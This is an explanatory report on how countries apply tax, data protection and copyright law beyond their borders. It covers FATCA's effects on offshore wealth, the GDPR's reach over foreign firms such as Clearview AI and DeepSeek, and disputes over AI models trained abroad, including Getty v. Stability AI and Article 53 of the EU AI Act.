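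De Simone and her colleagues found that investment in US shares from havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion relative to the comparison countries. The larger figure is a drop of about 21% between 2012 and 2015, according to *Good News and Bad News on Tax Evasion* (Andrews 2019). They also found that investment from haven accounts into the whole world fell by between $56.6 billion and $78.0 billion, but this estimate is less certain because many other governments were pursuing their own tax evaders in the same years.

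Some of the money probably moved into assets that banks do not report. After 2012, house prices rose about 4.2% more in countries that let foreigners buy freely than in countries that restrict them. More art also went into the Geneva Freeport, a warehouse where owners can store and trade art without paying customs duties. The art evidence fits this explanation well, but Americans fleeing FATCA can hardly account for much of the difference in house prices across whole countries.

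A fall in haven investment may also be the wrong measure, because an owner can start declaring her money without moving it. *The Offshore World According to FATCA*, a study of the banks' reports, found that US taxpayers held around $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in tax havens. That is far more than the amounts that left. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, similarly concludes that offshore wealth has not shrunk under the Common Reporting Standard, but tax authorities can see more of it. Researchers using Danish tax records estimated that the Standard had closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, though Parrinello warns that countries with weaker tax administrations may not do as well.

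Data on bank deposits also suggest that reporting works. In *Hidden Treasures*, Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) studied deposits from 39 countries and found that automatic exchange of information reduced foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres by 25% on average. FATCA appeared to have a weaker effect than the Common Reporting Standard, as one would expect, since the standard covers depositors from most of the world and FATCA does not.

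### Deposits in the United States

In their final paper, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) compared cross-border deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to September 2017. Countries adopted the Common Reporting Standard at different times, which helps to separate its effect from other events. Deposits in havens fell by 11.5%. They also checked whether the money had gone to the United States, the one large financial centre outside the Standard. In their working paper, deposits there rose by 10.9% relative to other countries that are not havens. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), puts the changes at about $45 billion out of the havens and $55 billion into the United States.

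The result for the havens is stronger than the one for the United States. Because the United States never adopted the Standard, the American rise had to be dated from the start of data collection elsewhere. The US central bank began to raise interest rates in December 2015, only weeks before collection began, and higher rates would also have attracted foreign deposits. The data also do not show whether the same people moved their money from the havens to the United States. Some relocation still seems likely, since evaders had moved to unco-operative havens after earlier agreements, and the United States was now the largest place left outside the Standard.

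### What the IRS did with the reports

Congress's forecasters expected FATCA to raise about $8 billion between 2010 and 2020. No one knows what it actually raised. The IRS had spent almost $683 million on it by 2024 but does not measure its effect on how much tax people pay. In 2018 auditors found that many banks' reports lacked valid taxpayer numbers, so the IRS could not match them to tax returns.

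In April 2026 TIGTA reported on an IRS search for people with very large foreign accounts who had not filed the required form. After removing bad data and people who had declared their accounts elsewhere, the IRS was left with 405 taxpayers. It referred 164 of them for possible examination and examined 12, five of whom had to pay a total of $39.7 million in extra tax. The IRS sent letters to the other 241, after which 34 corrected their returns and reported nearly $1.4 million in additional tax. None of the 241 received the $10,000 penalty for not filing.

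The 12 examinations raised an average of $3.3 million each. At that rate, examining the other 152 people would have raised about $500 million, although the IRS presumably started with the most promising cases. The division in charge lost 742 revenue agents in the 2025 fiscal year, so such examinations are unlikely to become more common soon.

The IRS replied that it must consider the facts of each case before it imposes penalties, and that the whole agency uses FATCA as a source of data. The auditors answered that the IRS could show no figures to support that second claim. The IRS had some reason to be cautious about penalties, though. Three of the 405 taxpayers supposedly held nearly $6 trillion between them, more than the $4 trillion estimated for all Americans' foreign accounts. Those entries must be errors, and others may be too.

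Critics also question whether FATCA produced the $10 billion that its defenders cite, which the IRS collected through its programme for voluntary disclosure of offshore accounts. Wolters Kluwer's *Is FATCA 'Much Ado About Nothing'?* argues that the programme would have raised this money without FATCA, and that most of it was penalties, not tax. The first claim is probably too dismissive, since people are more likely to confess when they expect their bank to report them. Still, it would be wrong to credit FATCA with every dollar that evaders paid after 2010.

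### Which intermediaries report honestly

A bank can report reliably because it knows its customers, keeps records anyway and has more to lose than any one customer is worth to it. Smaller intermediaries often don't have that much to lose. Parrinello describes research on leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not itself have to report 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries, because the rules let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and wealth managers. Customers controlled some of these intermediaries and so in effect reported on themselves.

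Intermediaries also struggle when an owner holds an account through a company. Tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of accounts held directly by individuals to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Britain they could match only 60% of the holding companies whose owners should have been reported. Any government that wants intermediaries to report on firms abroad would face the same problem, since a firm can use subsidiaries and resellers much as a rich family uses shell companies. The government would do best to put the reporting duty on a few large intermediaries with a lot of business to lose, and to forbid them to pass it on.

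### Americans abroad

FATCA has been hard on many of the roughly nine million Americans who live abroad, most of whom are not hiding anything. Suppose the Lisbon bank earns $400 a year from each of its 500 American customers but spends $600 a year checking and reporting on each one. It would save $100,000 a year by closing their accounts, which FATCA allows. Some European banks have refused American customers for roughly this reason. The number of people who renounced US citizenship rose from under 1,000 in 2009 to over 4,000 in 2015. Andrews reports that the researchers think FATCA was the main reason for many of them, though it is unclear how many were motivated by taxes.

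"Accidental Americans" have the strongest complaint. They are US citizens, usually because they were born in the United States, but have spent nearly all their lives elsewhere. Some discovered their citizenship only when a bank asked for a US taxpayer number.

Governments have offered partial remedies. EU law entitles legal residents to a basic payment account whatever their nationality, though not to a mortgage or an investment account, and the IRS has temporarily relaxed its rules on missing taxpayer numbers. Much of the hardship comes from taxing people by citizenship, which the United States did long before FATCA. The Common Reporting Standard causes less hardship because it is based on residence, and a bank in Lisbon cannot realistically refuse everyone who lives in Portugal.

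Americans must file a separate report if their foreign accounts total more than $10,000. The IRS used to let some late filers who came forward avoid a penalty, but it ended that procedure on 1 July 2026, according to 中央社's *美IRS取消逾期FBAR補報免罰 具美稅務身份者應及早檢視* (2026), a notice from the accounting firm PwC Taiwan. Late filers can still argue that they had reasonable cause.

### Unequal exchange

Other governments send Washington more information than they receive. The United States promised many of its partners some information in return, mainly on interest and dividends, but not on account balances or the owners behind companies. Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, calls this "organized hypocrisy" and argues that the refusal to reciprocate attracted foreign capital. American officials have acknowledged in the agreements that exchange should become more equal, but this requires a law that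 Congress has not passed. Its members have little reason to pass one, because American banks would bear the costs and lose some deposits, while foreign treasuries would collect the tax.

### The Belgian case

The most serious legal threat to FATCA in Europe comes from data protection law. In May 2023 Belgium's data protection authority prohibited the finance ministry from sending accidental Americans' data to the IRS. A Brussels court annulled the decision that December because the authority had not given adequate reasons, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA*. In April 2025 the authority ruled against the ministry again, this time ordering it to make the transfers comply with the law. The authority found breaches of the GDPR's rules on proportionality, transparency and transfers abroad, according to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*.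 Its main objection was that the reports cover people whom nobody suspects of evading tax.

Belgium's best defence may be that it signed its agreement with the United States in 2014, before the GDPR. Article 96 of the GDPR preserves earlier international agreements if they complied with the EU law of the time. The Brussels court referred 13 questions to the European Court of Justice in December 2025 (Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025)). MLex's *Belgian questions on GDPR compliance over bank data transfers to US* (2026) reports that they cover Article 96 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice often takes more than a year to answer such questions.

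The Court's answer could affect every EU country, because they all have similar agreements. It could also affect the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries also send bulk data about people who are not under suspicion. The leader of an accidental Americans' group has asked the EU's privacy board to confirm that its limits on large-scale transfers will still apply to tax data, according to Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*. If the Court rules against Belgium, the ministry will have to stop or change the transfers. Washington could then apply the 30% charge to Belgian banks that had obeyed both governments.

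## How does the GDPR bind companies with no office in Europe?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law at issue in the Belgian case, also applies to companies that have never had an office or an employee in Europe. It took effect in May 2018 and governs personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect or use it. The company must also tell people what it does with their data and, in many cases, delete it on request. Britain kept a nearly identical law, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU.

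FATCA could take 30% of a bank's American income before the money left the country. The GDPR has no such automatic charge, so a regulator must first rule that a foreign company has broken the law and then get it to comply or pay a fine.

### The tests in Article 3

Article 3(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers personal data that a company handles "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, even if its computers are elsewhere. An establishment can be a subsidiary, a branch or a very small office. In *Google Spain* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that similar wording in an earlier law covered Google's search engine, which an American company ran, because a Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it. A company that moves its headquarters and servers out of Europe but keeps a sales office there is therefore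 probably still bound.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR binds companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or monitor the behaviour of people there. Protection depends on where the people are, not on their citizenship. The law can protect an American tourist in Rome, but not a French citizen in New York who buys from an American shop.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained these tests in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019). HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019) stresses that Article 3 applies to each use of data separately, not to a company as a whole. A Singapore firm with customers in Germany and Japan has to follow the GDPR only for the data of its customers in Germany. Similarly, one employee in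 the EU doesn't bring all of a foreign company's data under the law, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*. In this respect, the GDPR reaches less far than the due diligence laws that use a sale in Europe to regulate a company's supply chain worldwide.

### A shop, a news site and a scraper

Suppose a shop in Ohio sells shoes online. Regulators look for signs that the shop intends to deal with people in the EU, and a website that Europeans can open isn't enough by itself. If the shop lists prices in euros and delivers to Germany, it is clearly offering goods to people in the EU, and the GDPR covers its German customers' names, addresses and payment details. Euro prices are weaker evidence if the shop refuses to deliver to Europe.

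An Ohio newspaper that covers local politics and sells subscriptions in dollars is not offering a service to Europeans, even if a few hundred of them read it. The GDPR may still bind the newspaper if its advertising follows readers in Berlin around the web, even if it never wanted readers there, because the Board's guidelines list behavioural advertising and tracking through cookies as possible kinds of monitoring. The newspaper's position is unclear, though, because the guidelines also say that collecting data online counts as monitoring only if the company has a purpose in mind for what it learns about people's behaviour.

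Even journalism might count as monitoring. In *Soriano v. Forensic News* (2021), the English Court of Appeal let a businessman's data protection claim against an American news site go ahead. The court thought it arguable that gathering and sorting information about him for articles was monitoring.

A company that scrapes (automatically copies) photographs of Europeans from websites and sells them only to American police offers nothing to anyone in Europe. The GDPR therefore applies only if the scraping amounts to monitoring or relates to monitoring. The dispute over Clearview AI is about this question.

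### Representatives and fines

A company that falls under the GDPR only through Article 3(2) must appoint a representative in the EU, unless its use of data is occasional and carries little risk. The representative receives letters from regulators and from people who want to see or delete their data. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined Locatefamily.com, a site that published people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for not having a representative.

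A representative does little to help a regulator collect a fine. The English High Court ruled in 2021 that people cannot sue a representative for the company's own breaches, and the Board's guidelines take a similar view. If representatives were liable, they would probably demand a deposit from their clients, which would give regulators some money they could collect. A company can currently satisfy the rule by paying a specialised firm to receive its mail.

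The most serious breaches carry a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lesser breaches, such as failing to appoint a representative, carry up to €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. Because the percentages apply to worldwide turnover, a company cannot lower the maximum fine by recording its sales in another country.

Basing the maximum fine on worldwide turnover can also make a fine larger than the European business is worth. Suppose the software company that moved to Singapore has worldwide turnover of €2 billion, including €100 million from the EU, where it makes €20 million a year in profit. Its maximum fine is €80 million, or four years of EU profit. If it has no assets in Europe, it might do better to leave the market and not pay, so a higher limit does not always give a regulator more leverage. Most fines are well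 below the maximum.

### The limit in Google v. CNIL

In 2015 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, ordered Google to remove certain search results about individuals from every version of its search engine. Google removed them from its European versions and offered to hide them on its other versions depending on the searcher's location. CNIL found this inadequate and fined the company €100,000.

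The European Court of Justice ruled in September 2019 that EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for all EU countries and, if necessary, prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The Court noted that many countries do not recognise a right to have search results removed, or balance it differently against the public's interest in information. It added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national regulator might order it after weighing that right against the public's interest. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020.

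The judgment limits what regulators can demand but does not change which companies they can regulate. It is easy to apply to a search engine, which can show different results in Paris and New York. It would be harder to apply to a database of faces, because the company either holds a photograph or does not, wherever its users are.

### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that scrapes photographs of faces from public websites into a database. Its software turns each face into numbers that represent its features. A customer, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph, and Clearview returns similar faces with information such as where each picture came from. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, puts the database at more than 60 billion images.

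Five European regulators have fined the company, mainly because it collected people's images without a legal basis and without telling them.

| Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

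Clearview's EU fines total about €96 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalties, and no EU regulator is known to have collected any of it. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, Clearview challenged only the British decision. After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

The Dutch authorities probably have little leverage over Clearview. It does not appear to have a bank balance in Amsterdam that they could seize, and it has already given up the European sales they could threaten. European regulators helped close that market. In 2021, for example, Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview. Such fines protect Europeans from searches by their own police, but they also leave the company with less to lose if it keeps their photographs.

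European authorities and campaigners have since turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors took up the case, the managers might have to avoid Europe, because they would risk arrest if they travelled there, just as the officer of the *Lotus* was arrested after he reached Turkey.

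American law has had more effect. In 2022 Clearview settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement, which gave people whose faces were in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then worth about $52 million. The Illinois law behind these cases is narrower than the GDPR, but American courts have power over Clearview and its assets.

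### The British appeal

Clearview initially won in Britain. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the British regulator's decisions, accepted that Clearview's business related to monitoring. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains that the tribunal still cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign governments, whose activities are outside the GDPR.

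The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), appealed and won on three of its four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Upper Tribunal's summary of its ruling of 6 October 2025, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), gives monitoring a broad meaning. A company can monitor people without any human watching them, by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data about them so that somebody can profile them later. Ashfords reports that the judges compared Clearview to a security camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody ever looks at the footage. Clearview's pictures can show people drinking, smoking or attending a sports match.

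The tribunal also held that the GDPR covers a company if its work relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a police force that uses its database. The activities of Clearview's foreign government customers may be outside the GDPR, but the tribunal held that this does not exempt Clearview, because it is a private company that sells a service.

This reading could extend the GDPR to many other companies that collect data about Europeans but sell nothing to them. A company that scrapes text to train an AI model is a less obvious case than Clearview, because it doesn't usually arrange the data into files on individuals. But a company that compiled profiles of people from their public posts would have trouble distinguishing itself from Clearview.

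Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) bases its description of the arguments on a document by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and argues that services to foreign states are exempt in any case. The judges will consider the exemption argument only if they accept that Clearview does no monitoring itself.

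The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must still decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was justified. The ICO would then have to collect any fine from a company in the United States.

Clearview nevertheless seems to take the case seriously. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete British data could end its business. A photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, so British data can be hard to identify. An American court might never enforce such an order, but a final ruling against Clearview could still worry investors and encourage regulators elsewhere.

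### Why American courts may refuse to help

A European regulator that cannot find a company's assets in Europe has to ask a court in the country where the assets are to enforce the fine. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penal laws. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), whether a law is penal depends on whether its purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate a private person. A GDPR fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so an American court would probably call it penal. Most US states also have statutes for enforcing foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines.

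The US Constitution is a further obstacle. Byrne reports that the judge in 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom cited a 1995 case in which a court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it violated the First Amendment. The same argument would help an American website that had published true information about a European, but would help less against a fine for poor security that let hackers steal customers' passwords.

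Private claims may have a better chance. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm, and a judgment that compensates them is not penal under the test from *Huntington*. Claimants would still have to show the American court that the European court had proper jurisdiction over the company, which is difficult if the company never did business there.

4chan has no British assets either, but it does have British users, and it could lose them if a court had the site blocked. Griffiths explains that Ofcom can ask for a block only while the service is still breaking its duties, not merely because a company has not paid. Ofcom wants Parliament to change this. If Parliament did, a company that had corrected its behaviour but wanted British users would still have a reason to pay.

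Ofcom has also achieved more than its unpaid fines suggest. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the sites Ofcom fined had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Another provider introduced age checks on pornography, and Ofcom fined it £730,000 in September 2026 for its earlier failures (Ofcom, 2026). If the aim is to keep children in Britain away from pornography, blocking British visitors and checking ages both count as successes, even if Ofcom never collects the fines.

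Some members of Congress want to protect American companies further through two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. The bills would let companies sue foreign regulators in the United States for trying to restrict Americans' speech, by removing the regulators' immunity in such cases. 4chan lost its case because of that immunity. Neither bill had become law when Byrne, who supports them, wrote about them in October 2026. Like a blocking law, such an act would protect a company's American assets but could not make a foreign country give the company access to its market.

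### Companies with something to lose

OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, when Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered it to stop using Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Over the next month it published more about how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users their age. The Garante then let the service return.

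The fine that followed had less effect. In December 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, partly for training its models without a proper legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had made its main changes almost three years earlier, when it lost access to a market it expected to grow.

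In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek initially answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, although Italians had been downloading its app. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

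In June 2025, after DeepSeek had ignored a request to withdraw its app from Germany, Berlin's regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China. EU law required Apple and Google to review the report and decide whether to remove the app. Both have large businesses in Germany, so they are much easier to pressure than DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

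DeepSeek has made concessions elsewhere. It suspended downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and resumed them about two months later, after changing its privacy policy. Italy's competition authority closed a separate investigation in early 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can produce false information. DeepSeek seems willing to change its notices to keep a market, but there is less evidence that it would change where it stores data or how it trains its models.

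Large companies with European offices rarely ignore regulators, but they often fight them in court. TikTok appealed against a £12.7 million British fine for illegally using the data of over 1.4 million children under 13, and lost in August 2026 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). Meta has gone to court over the size of the penalties that Ofcom can impose (Law360, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*). Meta, X and TikTok also challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, and lost (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

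Ofcom's chair told members of Parliament in October 2026 that X had changed its behaviour and that Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the companies are paying for many lawyers, which suggests that they expect the rules to bind them.

Appeals can delay payment for years. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, had imposed more than €3 billion in fines by the end of 2024 but had collected only about €20 million. Companies need not pay until the courts have decided their appeals. Unlike Clearview, Meta cannot simply wait for the regulator to give up, because its European offices, income and staff will still be there when the appeals end.

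### Did companies comply, block Europeans or leave?

The clearest evidence of blocking comes from American newspapers. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported in August 2018 that more than 1,000 American news sites were unavailable in Europe two months after the GDPR took effect. About a third of the 100 largest American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, had blocked readers in Europe.

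Blocking European users made sense for many companies. If a local newspaper earns $5,000 a year from advertisements to European readers, it saves money by blocking them if compliance would cost more than that. Some advertising technology companies also closed their European businesses, because their main product was the tracking that the GDPR restricts. Google and Facebook stayed, since they would have lost far more revenue by leaving.

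The effect on apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and roughly halved the number of new ones. The study covered both European and foreign developers, so it cannot show how many foreign companies left the European market. Many of the apps that left had few users.

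Other companies stayed and changed their practices. Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites and found that they used fewer outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect, particularly for requests involving personal data. Even sites with mostly non-European audiences cut back. This suggests that foreign companies responded to the law, but using fewer trackers doesn't show that they complied with all of it. Nobody has a reliable count of the small foreign companies that should follow the GDPR but don't, because regulators seldom investigate them.

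Blocking visitors ends a company's duties only from that point on. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025, after Britain's data regulator, the ICO, notified its owner of a planned fine over children's data. The regulator replied that leaving Britain would not excuse earlier breaches. Blocking would do even less for a scraper like Clearview, which can collect photographs of Europeans even if none of them visit its website.

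## Can a country set rules for AI training done elsewhere?

Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Developers can rent computers for it in many countries, so they can train a model in one country and sell it in another. The country where they sell the model can regulate the sale. Whether its rules also cover the training depends largely on how it writes them, as a photo agency's lawsuit in London showed.

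### A British company with computers abroad

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in 2023 for allegedly copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. Stability is a British company, and some of its developers worked in Britain. But it trained the model on computers outside the country, and the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this fatal to Getty's main claim.

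British copyright law gives owners the right to stop copying in the United Kingdom. Copying on a server in Virginia is a matter for American law, even if a British company does it. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped its training claim against Stability AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The court therefore never decided whether it is illegal in Britain to train a model on pictures without a licence. International law allows Britain to regulate what its own companies do abroad, but Britain has not used that power in its copyright statute.

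Getty still had a claim about the finished model. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. A British court would therefore judge the foreign training as if it had happened in Britain. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes the claim as a novel attempt to get around the territorial limits of copyright. If it had succeeded, downloading a generative model in the UK could have infringed copyright whenever the model had been trained on unlicensed work.

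Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim in her judgment of 4 November, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (High Court of Justice, 2025), though she accepted part of Getty's argument. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she found evidence that Stability had used Getty's pictures, probably in the United States. She also held that downloading the model weights, the numbers that training produces, counted as importing them. But Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not contain Getty's pictures and never had.

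The judgment also distinguishes downloading a model from using it remotely. A person in Leeds who uses a model on a foreign server through a website does not import it. So even if Getty's reading of the law were right, a developer could avoid liability by keeping the weights abroad and selling remote access to the model. The developers most at risk would be those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

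In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, but refused Stability permission to challenge a smaller trade mark finding against it (Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). The appeal concerns whether an infringing copy must contain a copy. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge as saying the answer has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. A win for Getty would leave some matters open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. For example, the appeal does not cover the training claim, which Getty abandoned.

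A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. If other courts agree that a model can contain copies, copyright owners will have a claim against some finished models wherever the developer trained them. This reasoning would not help the owner of a work that a model learned from but cannot reproduce.

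### Training where copying is lawful

In *Location Is All You Need*, Rättzén (2024) argues that cases like Getty's expose a loophole in international copyright. Countries disagree about whether developers may copy protected works for training, and each country's copyright law normally covers only copying on its own territory. A developer can therefore do the copying where it is lawful and sell the model in countries that would have forbidden the copying.

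Singapore lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, and a contract cannot remove that right. EU law has a similar exception for text and data mining, but a copyright owner can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. If a Paris newspaper has opted out, the software company that moved from California to Singapore would infringe French copyright by copying the newspaper's articles to a server in Paris for training. If the company copies them to a server in Singapore instead, French law probably does not apply to the copying, and the company can sell the resulting model to customers in Paris.

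A developer that moves its training abroad has to move only the computers and the data, which is much easier than moving its headquarters. But when Rättzén wrote, he knew of no developer that had moved its training to escape copyright law. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US patent office that copyright barriers could drive innovation to countries with looser rules. OpenAI was arguing for looser rules in the United States, so its warning is weak evidence of what it would do.

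The loophole also works only if the law where the training takes place permits the copying. Getty said it would use the London court's findings of fact in its separate US case against Stability, according to Pinsent Masons. A developer that trains in a country where the law is unsettled may still be sued there.

### The EU's answer in Article 53

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, links the copyright rules for training to the sale of the model. Under Article 53(1)(c), anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs.

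Article 53 does not specify whether this covers training outside the EU, but Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, states that it does. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the EU wanted to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage in the European market by training under laxer copyright rules.

*All AIs on the EU* (2025) objects that a recital does not have the legal force of an article, and that Article 53 itself contains no statement that it applies abroad. The European Court of Justice has long held that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot justify a reading that clearly contradicts it. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, asks whether a developer that obeyed the law where it trained a model can still release that model in Europe. Meta and Google supported the project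 behind his brief, though he states he worked independently. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

The critics can argue that a policy to comply with EU copyright law need only cover copying to which that law applies, so the Singapore company would need a policy only for any copying it does in Europe. Article 53 can also be read as making respect for opt-outs a condition of selling in the EU, wherever the copying takes place. The article's wording allows both readings, so it seems legitimate to use the recital to choose the second. It would be much harder to use the recital to turn lawful copying in Singapore into an infringement of French copyright.

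Quintais distinguishes copyright, which owners enforce themselves in court, from the AI Act, which resembles product safety law and relies on public enforcement. Under the second reading, the Paris newspaper could complain to the European Commission that the Singapore company had ignored its opt-out, and the Commission could fine the company. But the newspaper could not claim damages under French copyright for what happened on the Singapore server.

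Many large developers have accepted the rule anyway. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an EU code of practice that requires their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, to follow machine-readable opt-outs. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign the code.

The European Court of Justice may not decide soon whether EU copyright can apply to AI training done abroad. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, which claims that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court on 3 November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the use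 that the publisher's right covers (Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)). If the Court follows his advice, it will not have to rule on training abroad, though Like Company could still win its claim about Gemini's answers.

Szpunar did comment on the training questions, but he reserved the right to revise his views. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining usually covers training, as long as the developer does not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. This would make the EU's rules more similar to Singapore's, with the opt-out as the main remaining difference, and give developers less reason to train elsewhere.

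Rättzén accepts that the EU's approach closes the loophole, but worries that if many countries copy it, as they copied the GDPR, developers could face several conflicting copyright laws for a single training run. Brazil has already shown interest in the approach. The laws may not strictly conflict, though. Singapore permits a developer to use a newspaper's articles but does not require it to, so the developer could obey both Singapore's law and a stricter one by leaving the articles out. The London reinsurers in their antitrust case could likewise obey both countries' laws. The main burden would be that developers have to track every country's opt-outs and end up with less data.

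### What patent law does about foreign factories

Patent law faced a similar problem long before AI. Suppose a company holds a German patent on a method of making a drug. A competitor could use the method in a country where the company has no patent and ship the pills to Germany. International treaties therefore let the owner of a patented process stop imports of products made directly by that process. Rättzén suggests treating an AI model the same way, as the product of a process, and calls for countries to revise the copyright treaties together.

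The comparison is useful because patent law doesn't regulate the foreign factory, so the competitor can still make the drug and sell it elsewhere. Such a rule also has wide international support, unlike recital 106, which the EU adopted alone.

The rule also has limits that would matter for AI. In the United States, it does not cover a product that later steps have materially changed. Developers commonly adjust a model after its main training run or use one model's answers to train another, so courts would have to decide when a model had changed enough to be exempt. A US appeals court held in 2003 that the rule covers physical goods and not information. Model weights are information, so a treaty for AI would have to name them.

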